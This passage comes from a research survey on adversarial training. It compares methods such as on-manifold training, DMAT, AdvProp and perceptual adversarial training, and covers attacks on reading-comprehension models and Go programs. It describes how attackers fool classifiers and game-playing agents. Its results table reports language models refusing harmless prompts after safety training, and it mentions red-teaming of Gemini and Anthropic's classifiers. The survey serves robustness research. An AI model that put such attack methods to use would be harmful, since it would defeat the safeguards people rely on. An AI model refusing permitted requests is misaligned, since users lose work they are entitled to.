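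Those edits weren't made to fool anything. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful responses can score well on ordinary data but do worse on text produced under attack. An adversarial search may therefore find the examples on which a judge is least reliable.

### The effect on the retrained model

Morris and colleagues measured how the quality of adversarial examples affects a model trained on them. They attacked the 9,595 training reviews in MR, which gave 7,382 examples with TextFooler's original, looser thresholds and 825 with the strict ones. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times on each mixture. The looser examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the strict ones slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

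This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The loose examples made up 43 per cent of their training set and the strict ones 8 per cent of theirs, so the quantity of odd text might explain the difference. Training on 825 examples of each kind would have separated the two causes.

Yoo and Qi's comparison controls better for the method. A2T usually raised clean accuracy, whereas A2T-MLM, which takes its replacement words from BERT, always lowered it. Dyrmishi's readers confirmed the labels of examples from attacks like A2T-MLM only 55 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for TextFooler, which chooses synonyms much as A2T does. Nobody checked the labels of A2T's own training examples, but both results are consistent with BERT's replacements changing the true label more often than synonyms do.

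Some researchers use retraining to test the labels. *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that accuracy on ordinary data changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points after retraining, and treats this as a sign that most labels were right. This is weak evidence, because the model also trained on all the original examples, and their correct labels can outweigh a fair number of wrong ones.

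Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on AC-GAN images reduced clean accuracy, and they blamed unrealistic pictures. Wrong labels may also have contributed. In Song and colleagues' checks, workers rejected the intended label for 9 to 16 per cent of such images, and the supplement describing the training mentions no label check. Repeating the training without the images that workers reject would show how much of the loss comes from wrong labels rather than unrealistic pictures.

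## Effects on ordinary performance

Adversarial training usually reduces ordinary performance, and correct labels don't guarantee that it won't. One explanation is that norm-bounded examples lie off the data manifold, so the model has to learn noise patterns that never occur in real images, which makes its task harder. On this account, realistic adversarial examples should help, because they are inputs the model would otherwise get wrong at test time. A rival explanation attributes the loss to the limited size of training sets. Even a realistic, correctly labelled example can mislead a model if the rest of the data don't constrain it enough.

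### Examples that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the manifold account directly. They start with an image whose label is y and alter it to get x̃. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier f gets it wrong although y is still the most probable label:

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

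Here p is the true distribution of images and labels. To find such an image, an encoder turns the original into a code z, and the attack searches for the small change ζ that raises the classifier's loss the most:

$$\max_{\zeta}\;L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

Here dec is the decoder, and each number in the code can change by up to η = 0.3. Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class so that the search doesn't turn a 5 into a 6. These generators are VAE-GANs, which add a GAN's discriminator to an encoder and decoder.

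The experiments use four datasets. FONTS is artificial and contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, slants, sizes and rotations. The program that draws the letters serves as the decoder, so the manifold is known exactly. VAE-GANs learn the manifolds for the other three datasets, which are EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA.

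Stutz and colleagues also used FONTS to check norm-bounded examples. When they looked for the point on the manifold closest to each example, they almost always got the original image back, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. This makes sense because a well-trained classifier has low loss nearly everywhere on the manifold, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to leave it.

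Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images, five times for each size, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On FONTS, on-manifold training with the exact decoder clearly lowered the test error, especially with few training images. The benefit remained when a learned generator, a VAE-GAN, replaced the exact decoder. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. The paper plots these effects as curves and doesn't include a table of test errors.

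On FONTS and EMNIST, random changes to the code didn't help, so the gain came from the adversarial search. Adversarially chosen shifts, slants, sizes and rotations, which need no learned generator, restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST and did better than random ones. These comparisons are better evidence that adversarial selection helps than GAT provides, but the random changes stayed close to the training images. Stutz and colleagues did not compare their method with training on entirely new letters from the FONTS program, which could generate any number of correctly labeled letters.

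The benefit also depends on the labels. When one generator covered all the classes, the search sometimes crossed from one class into another, even with η reduced to 0.1. Test error was then slightly higher than with ordinary training.

Stutz and colleagues use the same definition to dispute the proof by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness reduces accuracy. In a simplified version of that proof, each input has one feature that usually matches the label and another that clusters around m for one class and −m for the other. The attacker may shift the second feature by 2m, which turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other. Stutz and colleagues object that this shift can change the correct label, in which case the classifier should change its answer. The proof is valid for the attacker it describes, but it doesn't establish a trade-off for attacks that preserve the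 label.

### Training on both kinds of example

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, applied the idea to more varied pictures. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each of these photographs, and 7,200 test photographs, with the closest picture StyleGAN could produce. Every picture therefore lies exactly on the generator's manifold, the set of pictures it can produce.

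Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), attacks each picture twice, once through its pixels and once through its style code w:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here g is StyleGAN, ε is 4/255 and η is 0.02. The table compares DMAT with training on one kind of attack. The last two columns give accuracy under 50-step attacks on the StyleGAN versions.

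| Training | Clean: StyleGAN versions | Clean: original photographs | Pixel attack | Style-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attack, 5 steps | 73.31% | 71.08% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Style-code attack, 1 step | 80.77% | 79.15% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Style-code attack, 5 steps | 78.10% | 73.88% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 74.72% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

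On the StyleGAN versions, training on pixel attacks lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Training on style-code attacks raised it by 3.4 to 6.1 points but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. DMAT raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and kept nearly all of the protection that pixel-attack training gives. Training on the stronger style-code attack gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy than training on the one-step version, so staying on the manifold doesn't fully remove the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

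The measured gains are even larger on original photographs, but every classifier in the table was trained on StyleGAN versions. The ordinary classifier's 67.21 per cent therefore partly reflects the switch from generated pictures to real ones. A developer with the original photographs would train on them, and Lin and colleagues don't report the resulting accuracy. Even training on pixel attacks raised accuracy on the original photographs by 3.9 points.

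They also left out a control with random changes to the style code, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the search. They then combined DMAT with TRADES, a norm-bounded method that penalises a model for giving different answers to the clean and altered versions of an image. Clean accuracy was 73.17 per cent, higher than the 69.88 per cent for TRADES alone but lower than with ordinary training.

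### How correct data can raise test error

The manifold account treats every realistic adversarial example as a test error worth correcting. But searching for these examples doesn't find them in their natural proportions, and correcting one error can cause others. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues give a simple example with three features and no noise. The numbers below are one case of it.

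Suppose the true rule multiplies the three features by the weights (2, 0, 1) and adds the results. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output, 2, the learner picks (1, 1, 1) instead. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

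Whether this matters depends on how large each feature usually is. With λ₁ and λ₂ for the average squared sizes of the first two features, and assuming that the features are uncorrelated, the test error is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-2)^2+\lambda_2(\hat\theta_2-0)^2$$

where θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the learned weights. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, the correctly labelled extra point raises the error from 4 to 11. If both are 1, it lowers the error from 4 to 2.

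The general result splits the effect into a benefit and a possible cost:

$$L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The vector v is the part of the true weights that the learner recovers from the extra data, and w is the part it still has not recovered. The matrix Σ holds the average products of the features, and here it has λ₁ and λ₂ on its diagonal. In the example, v is (1, 1, 0) and w is (1, −1, 0). The benefit is 11 and the second term is −18, so the error rises by 7. This happens even though the extra point is realistic and correctly labelled. Because the learner favours small weights, it spreads the new information over two features, and a wrong weight on the second adds a lot of error.

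Small changes to existing inputs can have a similar effect. Raghunathan and colleagues fit a smooth curve to a rule shaped like a staircase. With only a few training points, the ordinary fit is nearly a straight line and predicts well. Adding slightly shifted copies of the points forces the curve to follow the flat steps near them, which makes it predict badly where data are scarce. The problem disappears once the original and shifted points together cover every direction in which the curve can vary. This is consistent with the finding that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows.

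This also suggests a remedy, the robust self-training that was compared with PUAT. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), a forerunner of the later paper, explains why this method needs no new human labels. In the staircase problem, the ordinary model already predicts well on the extra inputs, so it can label them. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, self-training never produces a higher ordinary error than the model that supplied the labels.

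On real photographs, extra unlabelled data recovers only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent. The same images raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 95.2 to 96.4 per cent, so the gap between the two narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

Training against changes of viewpoint, by contrast, can slightly raise accuracy on clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. Training on the worst of ten random versions raised clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, and training on a single random version raised it to 95.1. Choosing the worst version helped only under attack, where accuracy was 73.9 per cent, compared with 67.7 for training on a single random version.

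*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) reports that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of five image datasets, while training on natural alterations mostly did not. The exceptions were Gaussian noise on three datasets and Gaussian blur on one, and those drops were smaller than with adversarial training. An augmentation can therefore avoid the usual drop in clean accuracy without a search for inputs the model gets wrong.

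### Norm-bounded examples that raise accuracy

AdvProp, a norm-bounded method, improves clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so unrealistic examples do not always do harm. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trace the usual loss of clean accuracy to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a mixed batch gives a mean and spread that suit neither.

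AdvProp therefore keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the network.

After training with AdvProp, the network uses only its main layers and discards the auxiliary ones. Conventional training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images lowered the accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large and more accurate network, from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent.

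Separate normalisation isn't always necessary. Conventional mixing, with pixel changes limited to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 85.1 per cent, almost as high as AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks handle two kinds of image better, and that earlier studies found harm partly because they used a limit of 16. Attack strength also matters for small networks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6 per cent with a limit of 1 but 77.1 per cent with a limit of 4.

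Removing the norm limit changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the three networks tested, though five steps of size 1 can't move a pixel far even without a limit. The result gives no evidence that lifting the limit is what makes adversarial examples useful.

Plain augmentation can match AdvProp on small networks. AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations, added 0.5 points to EfficientNet-B0, compared with 0.3 for AdvProp with the limit of 4. On EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp added 0.9 points, AutoAugment 0.5 and the two together 1.2, so the adversarial images helped even when AutoAugment was already in use. AdvProp uses much more computation, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a version limited to the computation of ordinary training performed far worse than the original.

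### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on norm-bounded training treats the loss of accuracy as a learning problem, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. In common image datasets, images from different classes usually differ by more than twice the norm limit, so an attack within the limit can't make one class look like another.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, attribute part of the loss in ordinary performance to features that are hard to learn during adversarial training. They argue that an ordinarily trained model can help by making these features easier to learn and by guiding the robust model towards correct answers. Robust self-training also uses an ordinary model for guidance, in the form of labels.

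Researchers disagree about how to treat training images close to the border between two classes. Some give these images more weight because they are the easiest to attack. Others weaken the attack on them, because training the model to label every nearby picture confidently can make the border needlessly complicated. Bunzel's 2026 comparison indicates that such methods have not closed the gap in ordinary performance in practice.

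### Results side by side

The table compares results with and without each method. The figures are accuracy unless the row describes errors or refusals, where lower is better. If a method helped on one test but hurt or made little difference on another, the row gives both results.

| Study | Method and test | Without | With | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | On-manifold training, FONTS | – | Lower error | Exact generator supplies new data |
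| Lin and colleagues | DMAT, StyleGAN versions | 74.7% | 78.0% | No plain-augmentation control |
| Xie and colleagues | AdvProp, ImageNet | 84.5% | 85.2% | Extra computation |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | AC-GAN images, MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | No plain-augmentation control |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | GAT, LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | No plain-augmentation control |
| Zhang and colleagues | PUAT, CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 80.2%; 59.0% | 83.0%; 52.0% | Unlabelled data |
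| Gowal and colleagues | Adversarial mixing, smiling | 90.2% | 92.3% | No repeated runs |
| Mao and colleagues | DAT, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.5% | Random code changes do nearly as well |
| Wong and Kolter | CVAE images, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.6% | Extra corrupted photographs |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP-guided images, ViT-B | 79.9% | 79.6% | Teacher with far more data |
| Yeo and colleagues | Adversarial prompts, depth error | 2.35 | 2.49 | Extra data |
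| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN, SST | 83.1% | 83.0% | No adversarial selection |
| Huang and Chang | SynPG, SST-2 | 91.9% | 88.9% | Faulty paraphrases |
| Huang and colleagues | AMRPG, SST-2 | 92.2% | 91.6% | No adversarial selection |
| Min and colleagues | Swapped sentences, MNLI | 84% | 84% | Very few added examples |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Rewriting rules, sentiment error | 22.1% | 21.3% | Within variation between runs |
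| Yoo and Qi | A2T, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.5% | Extra data |
| Ivgi and Berant | Online BFF, IMDB | 93.4% | 94.2% | 271 times the computation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | 2 | 2 | Test too easy to show harm |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Successful questions, original test; outside tests | 73.5%; 46.6% | 72.6%; 42.2% | Possible label errors |
| Wallace and colleagues | 20 rounds, familiar passages | About 79% | 84.4% | Only ten passages |
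| Bartolo and colleagues | AdversarialQA, SQuAD | 73.2% | 74.2% | Extra data |
| WildTeaming | Reworded harmless prompts refused | 0.8% | 1.6% | Tests resemble training prompts |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Harmless requests refused, 5% refusals in training | 3% | 22% | No harmless look-alikes in training |
| Wang and colleagues | XSTest prompts refused | 20.0% | 40.9% | Score may include harmful prompts |
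| Sharma and colleagues | Ordinary traffic refused | – | +0.38 points | Average over all topics |

Experiments with random controls are the most useful for judging the adversarial search. Choosing hard examples clearly improved clean accuracy in on-manifold training and on Gowal's faces. It made almost no difference for DAT, the CVAE images or rotations, and it slightly increased error in the depth experiment. Selecting only the questions that had fooled BERT considerably worsened results on outside tests. The manifold account doesn't easily explain that result, because people wrote all the questions about real passages.

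*AI Alignment* describes adversarial training as a way to expand the training distribution, which plain augmentation also does. Its claim that unrestricted examples eliminate the harm to ordinary performance is too strong. Such examples lowered clean accuracy with AC-GAN images, SynPG's paraphrases and PUAT on CIFAR-100. Lifting the norm limit is also not necessary to avoid the harm, since norm-bounded examples raised clean accuracy with AdvProp on ImageNet and FreeLB on text.

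The two results the survey cites don't support the general claim either. Redwood's test could have missed a threefold rise in overlooked injuries, and DAT's small gain on ResNet-50 came almost entirely from augmentation. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that ordinary performance often drops only slightly, and sometimes improves, when the examples are realistic, correctly labeled and added to plenty of varied ordinary data. Even then, a model can score well on a familiar test set but get worse elsewhere, as happened with the questions that had fooled BERT.

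## Protection against attacks not seen in training

High accuracy on images from the generator used in training is weak evidence of protection against other attacks, because it measures performance only on images that one generator and one search method can produce. An attacker can repeat the search against the retrained model, retrain the generator, or use a kind of attack that the training didn't include.

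The strongest evidence of robustness comes from adaptive tests, in which the testers know the defence and design their attack to beat it. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 work this way. Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic paid or invited people to keep revising their attacks on its classifiers. A better attacker may later beat a defence that passed such a test, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

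### Moving a distractor sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ran an early test of this kind on models that answer questions about a paragraph. At the end of the paragraph, they added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model's answer changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

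They then trained a model called BiDAF on the original data plus a copy of each example with a distractor at the end of the paragraph. For a second test, they moved the distractor to the start and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The scores are out of 100 and give partial credit.

| Test paragraphs | Original training | With distractors in training |
|---|---|---|
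| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining added 35.6 points on the familiar distractors but only 4.9 on the altered ones. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. They changed the position and the fake answers together, so we can't tell from the test which shortcut mattered more. Varying the position of the training distractors would have removed the first shortcut.

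### Retraining the generator

Song and colleagues left their generator fixed and searched for codes that fooled the classifier. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, instead retrain the generator itself against the classifier. They start with a GAN that already draws realistic digits and add a second goal, measured by

$$l_{\text{fool}}=f(\hat x)_y-\max_{c\neq y}f(\hat x)_c$$

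Here f(x̂)_c is the classifier's score for class c on the generated image x̂, and y is the label given to the generator. The value is negative when the classifier scores a wrong class higher than y.

The two goals conflict, because changes that make a digit more misleading tend to make it less realistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore multiply the two losses after passing each through a function s:

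$$l=s(l_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(l_{\text{fool}}),\qquad s(u)=\begin{cases}1+e^{u} & u\le 0\\ 2+u & u>0\end{cases}$$

The function flattens out below zero, so the generator gains little from making an already misclassified digit more misleading. In some randomly chosen training steps, the generator trains only on realism.

To test adversarial training, they repeated the following round on MNIST digits:

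1. Reset the generator to its original state and retrain it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 images and add them to all the earlier training data.
3. Train the classifier on the whole collection until its accuracy is almost 100 per cent.

After retraining, over 80 per cent of the generator's images fooled the classifier, both in the first few rounds and 30 rounds later, when the classifier had trained on more than two million generated images. By contrast, training quickly stopped the attack of Song and colleagues, whose generator never changed. The low error rates that Poursaeed and colleagues measured after training on Song's images therefore do not show how well the classifier would do against a generator that adapts.

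Some of the digits counted in the attack's 80 per cent success rate may be badly drawn. In a separate experiment against Kolter and Wong's certified classifier, paid workers confirmed the intended label for 80 per cent of the images. Dunn and colleagues report no such check on the training rounds, and the share of wrong labels may grow as the classifier improves. Wrong labels would inflate the attack's success rate and make the retraining less effective. Still, the sharp difference from Song's attack suggests that much of the generator's success comes from adapting to the classifier.

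### Go programs and their known weakness

The board game Go avoids the labelling problem because its rules determine who won. It also has no built-in conflict between playing well against ordinary opponents and against hostile ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, despite playing poorly in general. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the group. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

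Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the attack.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
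- They also built a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network design caused the weakness.

The first two defences stopped the attacks used in training. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round experiment each new version soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers. The table gives their results by the number of steps in the program's look-ahead search before each move.

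| Program | Attacker | Search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
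| After nine rounds | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating the board stops KataGo from taking stones back. The other attackers all used variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and equally easy to defend against, but what the programs had learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

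The attacks also took much less computation than building the programs. The gift attacker used 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training, the ninth-round attacker 26 per cent, and the new cyclic attacker less than 5 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a model can train on many examples without learning the general idea behind them. But KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this caused the blind spot. Image and text classifiers learn differently, so they may not fail in the same way.

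### Limiting visual difference

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) tries to cover many attacks at once by limiting how different the altered photograph looks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure this difference by passing both pictures through an image-recognition network and comparing its internal responses:

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2$$

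Here φ(x) lists the network's responses to picture x at every layer, rescaled so that no layer dominates. PAT works like norm-bounded training, but it limits this distance instead of the pixel norm.

The measure agrees well with human judgement. When people saw pairs of original and altered pictures, the share of pairs they called different had a correlation of 0.94 with the distance. Attacks that were about equally noticeable had similar distances, although their pixel norms varied widely, so a single limit on the distance can cover several kinds of attack.

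The table gives results on a hundred ImageNet classes. The "all five" column counts a photograph only if the model classifies it correctly under each of five attacks, none of which PAT uses in training: two norm-bounded attacks, spatial distortion, recolouring, and changes to the compressed JPEG version.

| Training | Clean | All five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
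| ℓ∞ attack | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 attack | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| One of the five, chosen at random each step | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT's 32.5 per cent is more than double the next best score, but PAT reduces clean accuracy by 16.5 points. Its lead also depends on which methods it is compared with. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a slower method that trains on whichever attack currently does the most damage. It scored 21.4 per cent against all the attacks together, close to the 21.9 per cent for the same version of PAT, which took a quarter of the time and hadn't trained on those attacks. A second version of PAT scored 27.8 per cent, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6 per cent, compared with 84.0 for the slower method.

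The attacks in these tests are unseen only in a limited sense, because most of their images fall within or close to the distance PAT trained on. A sticker covering part of a photograph or a newly generated picture can fall well outside it. PAT is still a bounded method, although its limit follows human vision better than a norm does. It is not secure even within that limit, since its accuracy was 2.4 per cent under the strongest perceptual attack. In GAT's comparison with other attacks, PAT was slightly less robust than GAT and had much lower clean accuracy.

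### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

ImageNet-UA, introduced by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, forbids developers from training on the attacks in the test. Its main version has eight, which add snow or wood-grain patterns, warp the picture, lower its resolution or make similar changes. Each attack adjusts its own settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to raise the classifier's loss. The overall score is the average accuracy across the eight attacks:

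$$\text{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the classifier and ε_A limits the strength of attack A. The table comes from a later edition of the paper, which covers newer models. CutMix is a plain augmentation that pastes part of one photograph into another, and DINOv2 is a large model pretrained on unlabelled images.

| Model and training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
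|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 limit 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

The best UA2 score in this comparison is only 27.7 per cent, from a model without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained model scores 25.8 per cent. Adversarial training at the limits shown improves the ResNet-50's accuracy against unforeseen attacks but lowers its clean accuracy by at least 20 points. An ℓ2 limit of 1 lowers clean accuracy by only 7 points, but the UA2 score is then 6.4 per cent. None of these models trained on unrestricted adversarial examples, so the table provides a baseline for such training but doesn't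 show whether it would do better.

An average also hides weak points. The ViT-base classifies only 8.1 per cent of photographs correctly under the most damaging of the eight attacks, so an attacker free to choose among them could reduce its accuracy to that level or lower. Because the attacks are now public, developers can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven other attacks for tuning, but a model that scores well would still need testing against new ones.

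### Too many inputs to cover

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why classifiers are so easy to fool. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sample this set by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident enough.

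For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A second method, which estimates how many independent numbers are needed to describe the images, gave at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for photographs. The volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would, and most of them look like noise.

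A simple model links this to small attacks. If the network's set is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D, the average squared distance to it from a random image is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. As d grows towards D, the first term falls to zero. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance drops from about 500 to about 50, so almost any picture has a wrong class nearby. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions also tended to have higher robust accuracy, though even the most robust remained far from human perception.

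Salvatore and colleagues' results don't show that no training set could cover so many wrong inputs. They measured robustness to norm-bounded attacks, and images that look like noise don't count as unrestricted adversarial examples because people can't label them. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation either. Even in 20 dimensions, trying ten values along each would take 10²⁰ examples, yet ordinary training teaches a network to recognise new photographs from a few thousand per class. Learning depends on generalising from examples, and the Go programs failed to do this even for a pattern that amateurs easily grasp.

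### The value of partial protection

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Redwood's training doubled the time people needed to find a failure. In Go, the training made attacks harder only when the program also searched enough. The new cyclic attacker won only 4 per cent of games against the nine-round program when the program used 4,096 steps of search, and training the attacker further barely helped. When the program used 256 steps, however, the attacker learned to win sooner in its training than the original attacker had against the undefended KataGo.

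Making attacks harder to find helps less if they can be reused. Finding the first cyclic attack took a lot of computation, but people could then copy it by hand. But Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a known attack takes little computation compared with finding it. A developer who notices attacks quickly and can retrain may be able to keep up, provided that one failure does little harm.

They also suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck in their experiment, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence, so faster methods would help. For images, Dunn and colleagues already have a generator that, once retrained, produces examples 400 to 2,000 times as fast as the search of Song and colleagues.

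The evidence is mixed on whether training on more varied examples protects better against unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained on four attacks together and tested on a perceptual attack that was not among them. Two ways of combining the four gave 8.6 and 10.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 6.3 per cent after training on the ℓ2 attack alone, but choosing one of the four at random at each step gave only 1.8 per cent. On the ImageNet classes, choosing one of five attacks at random gave 16.1 per cent, below the 22.0 per cent for ℓ2 training. PAT did better than both approaches on each dataset, with 13.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 29.2 per cent on the ImageNet classes. This suggests that a broad definition of the allowed changes can protect better than a longer list of separate attacks.
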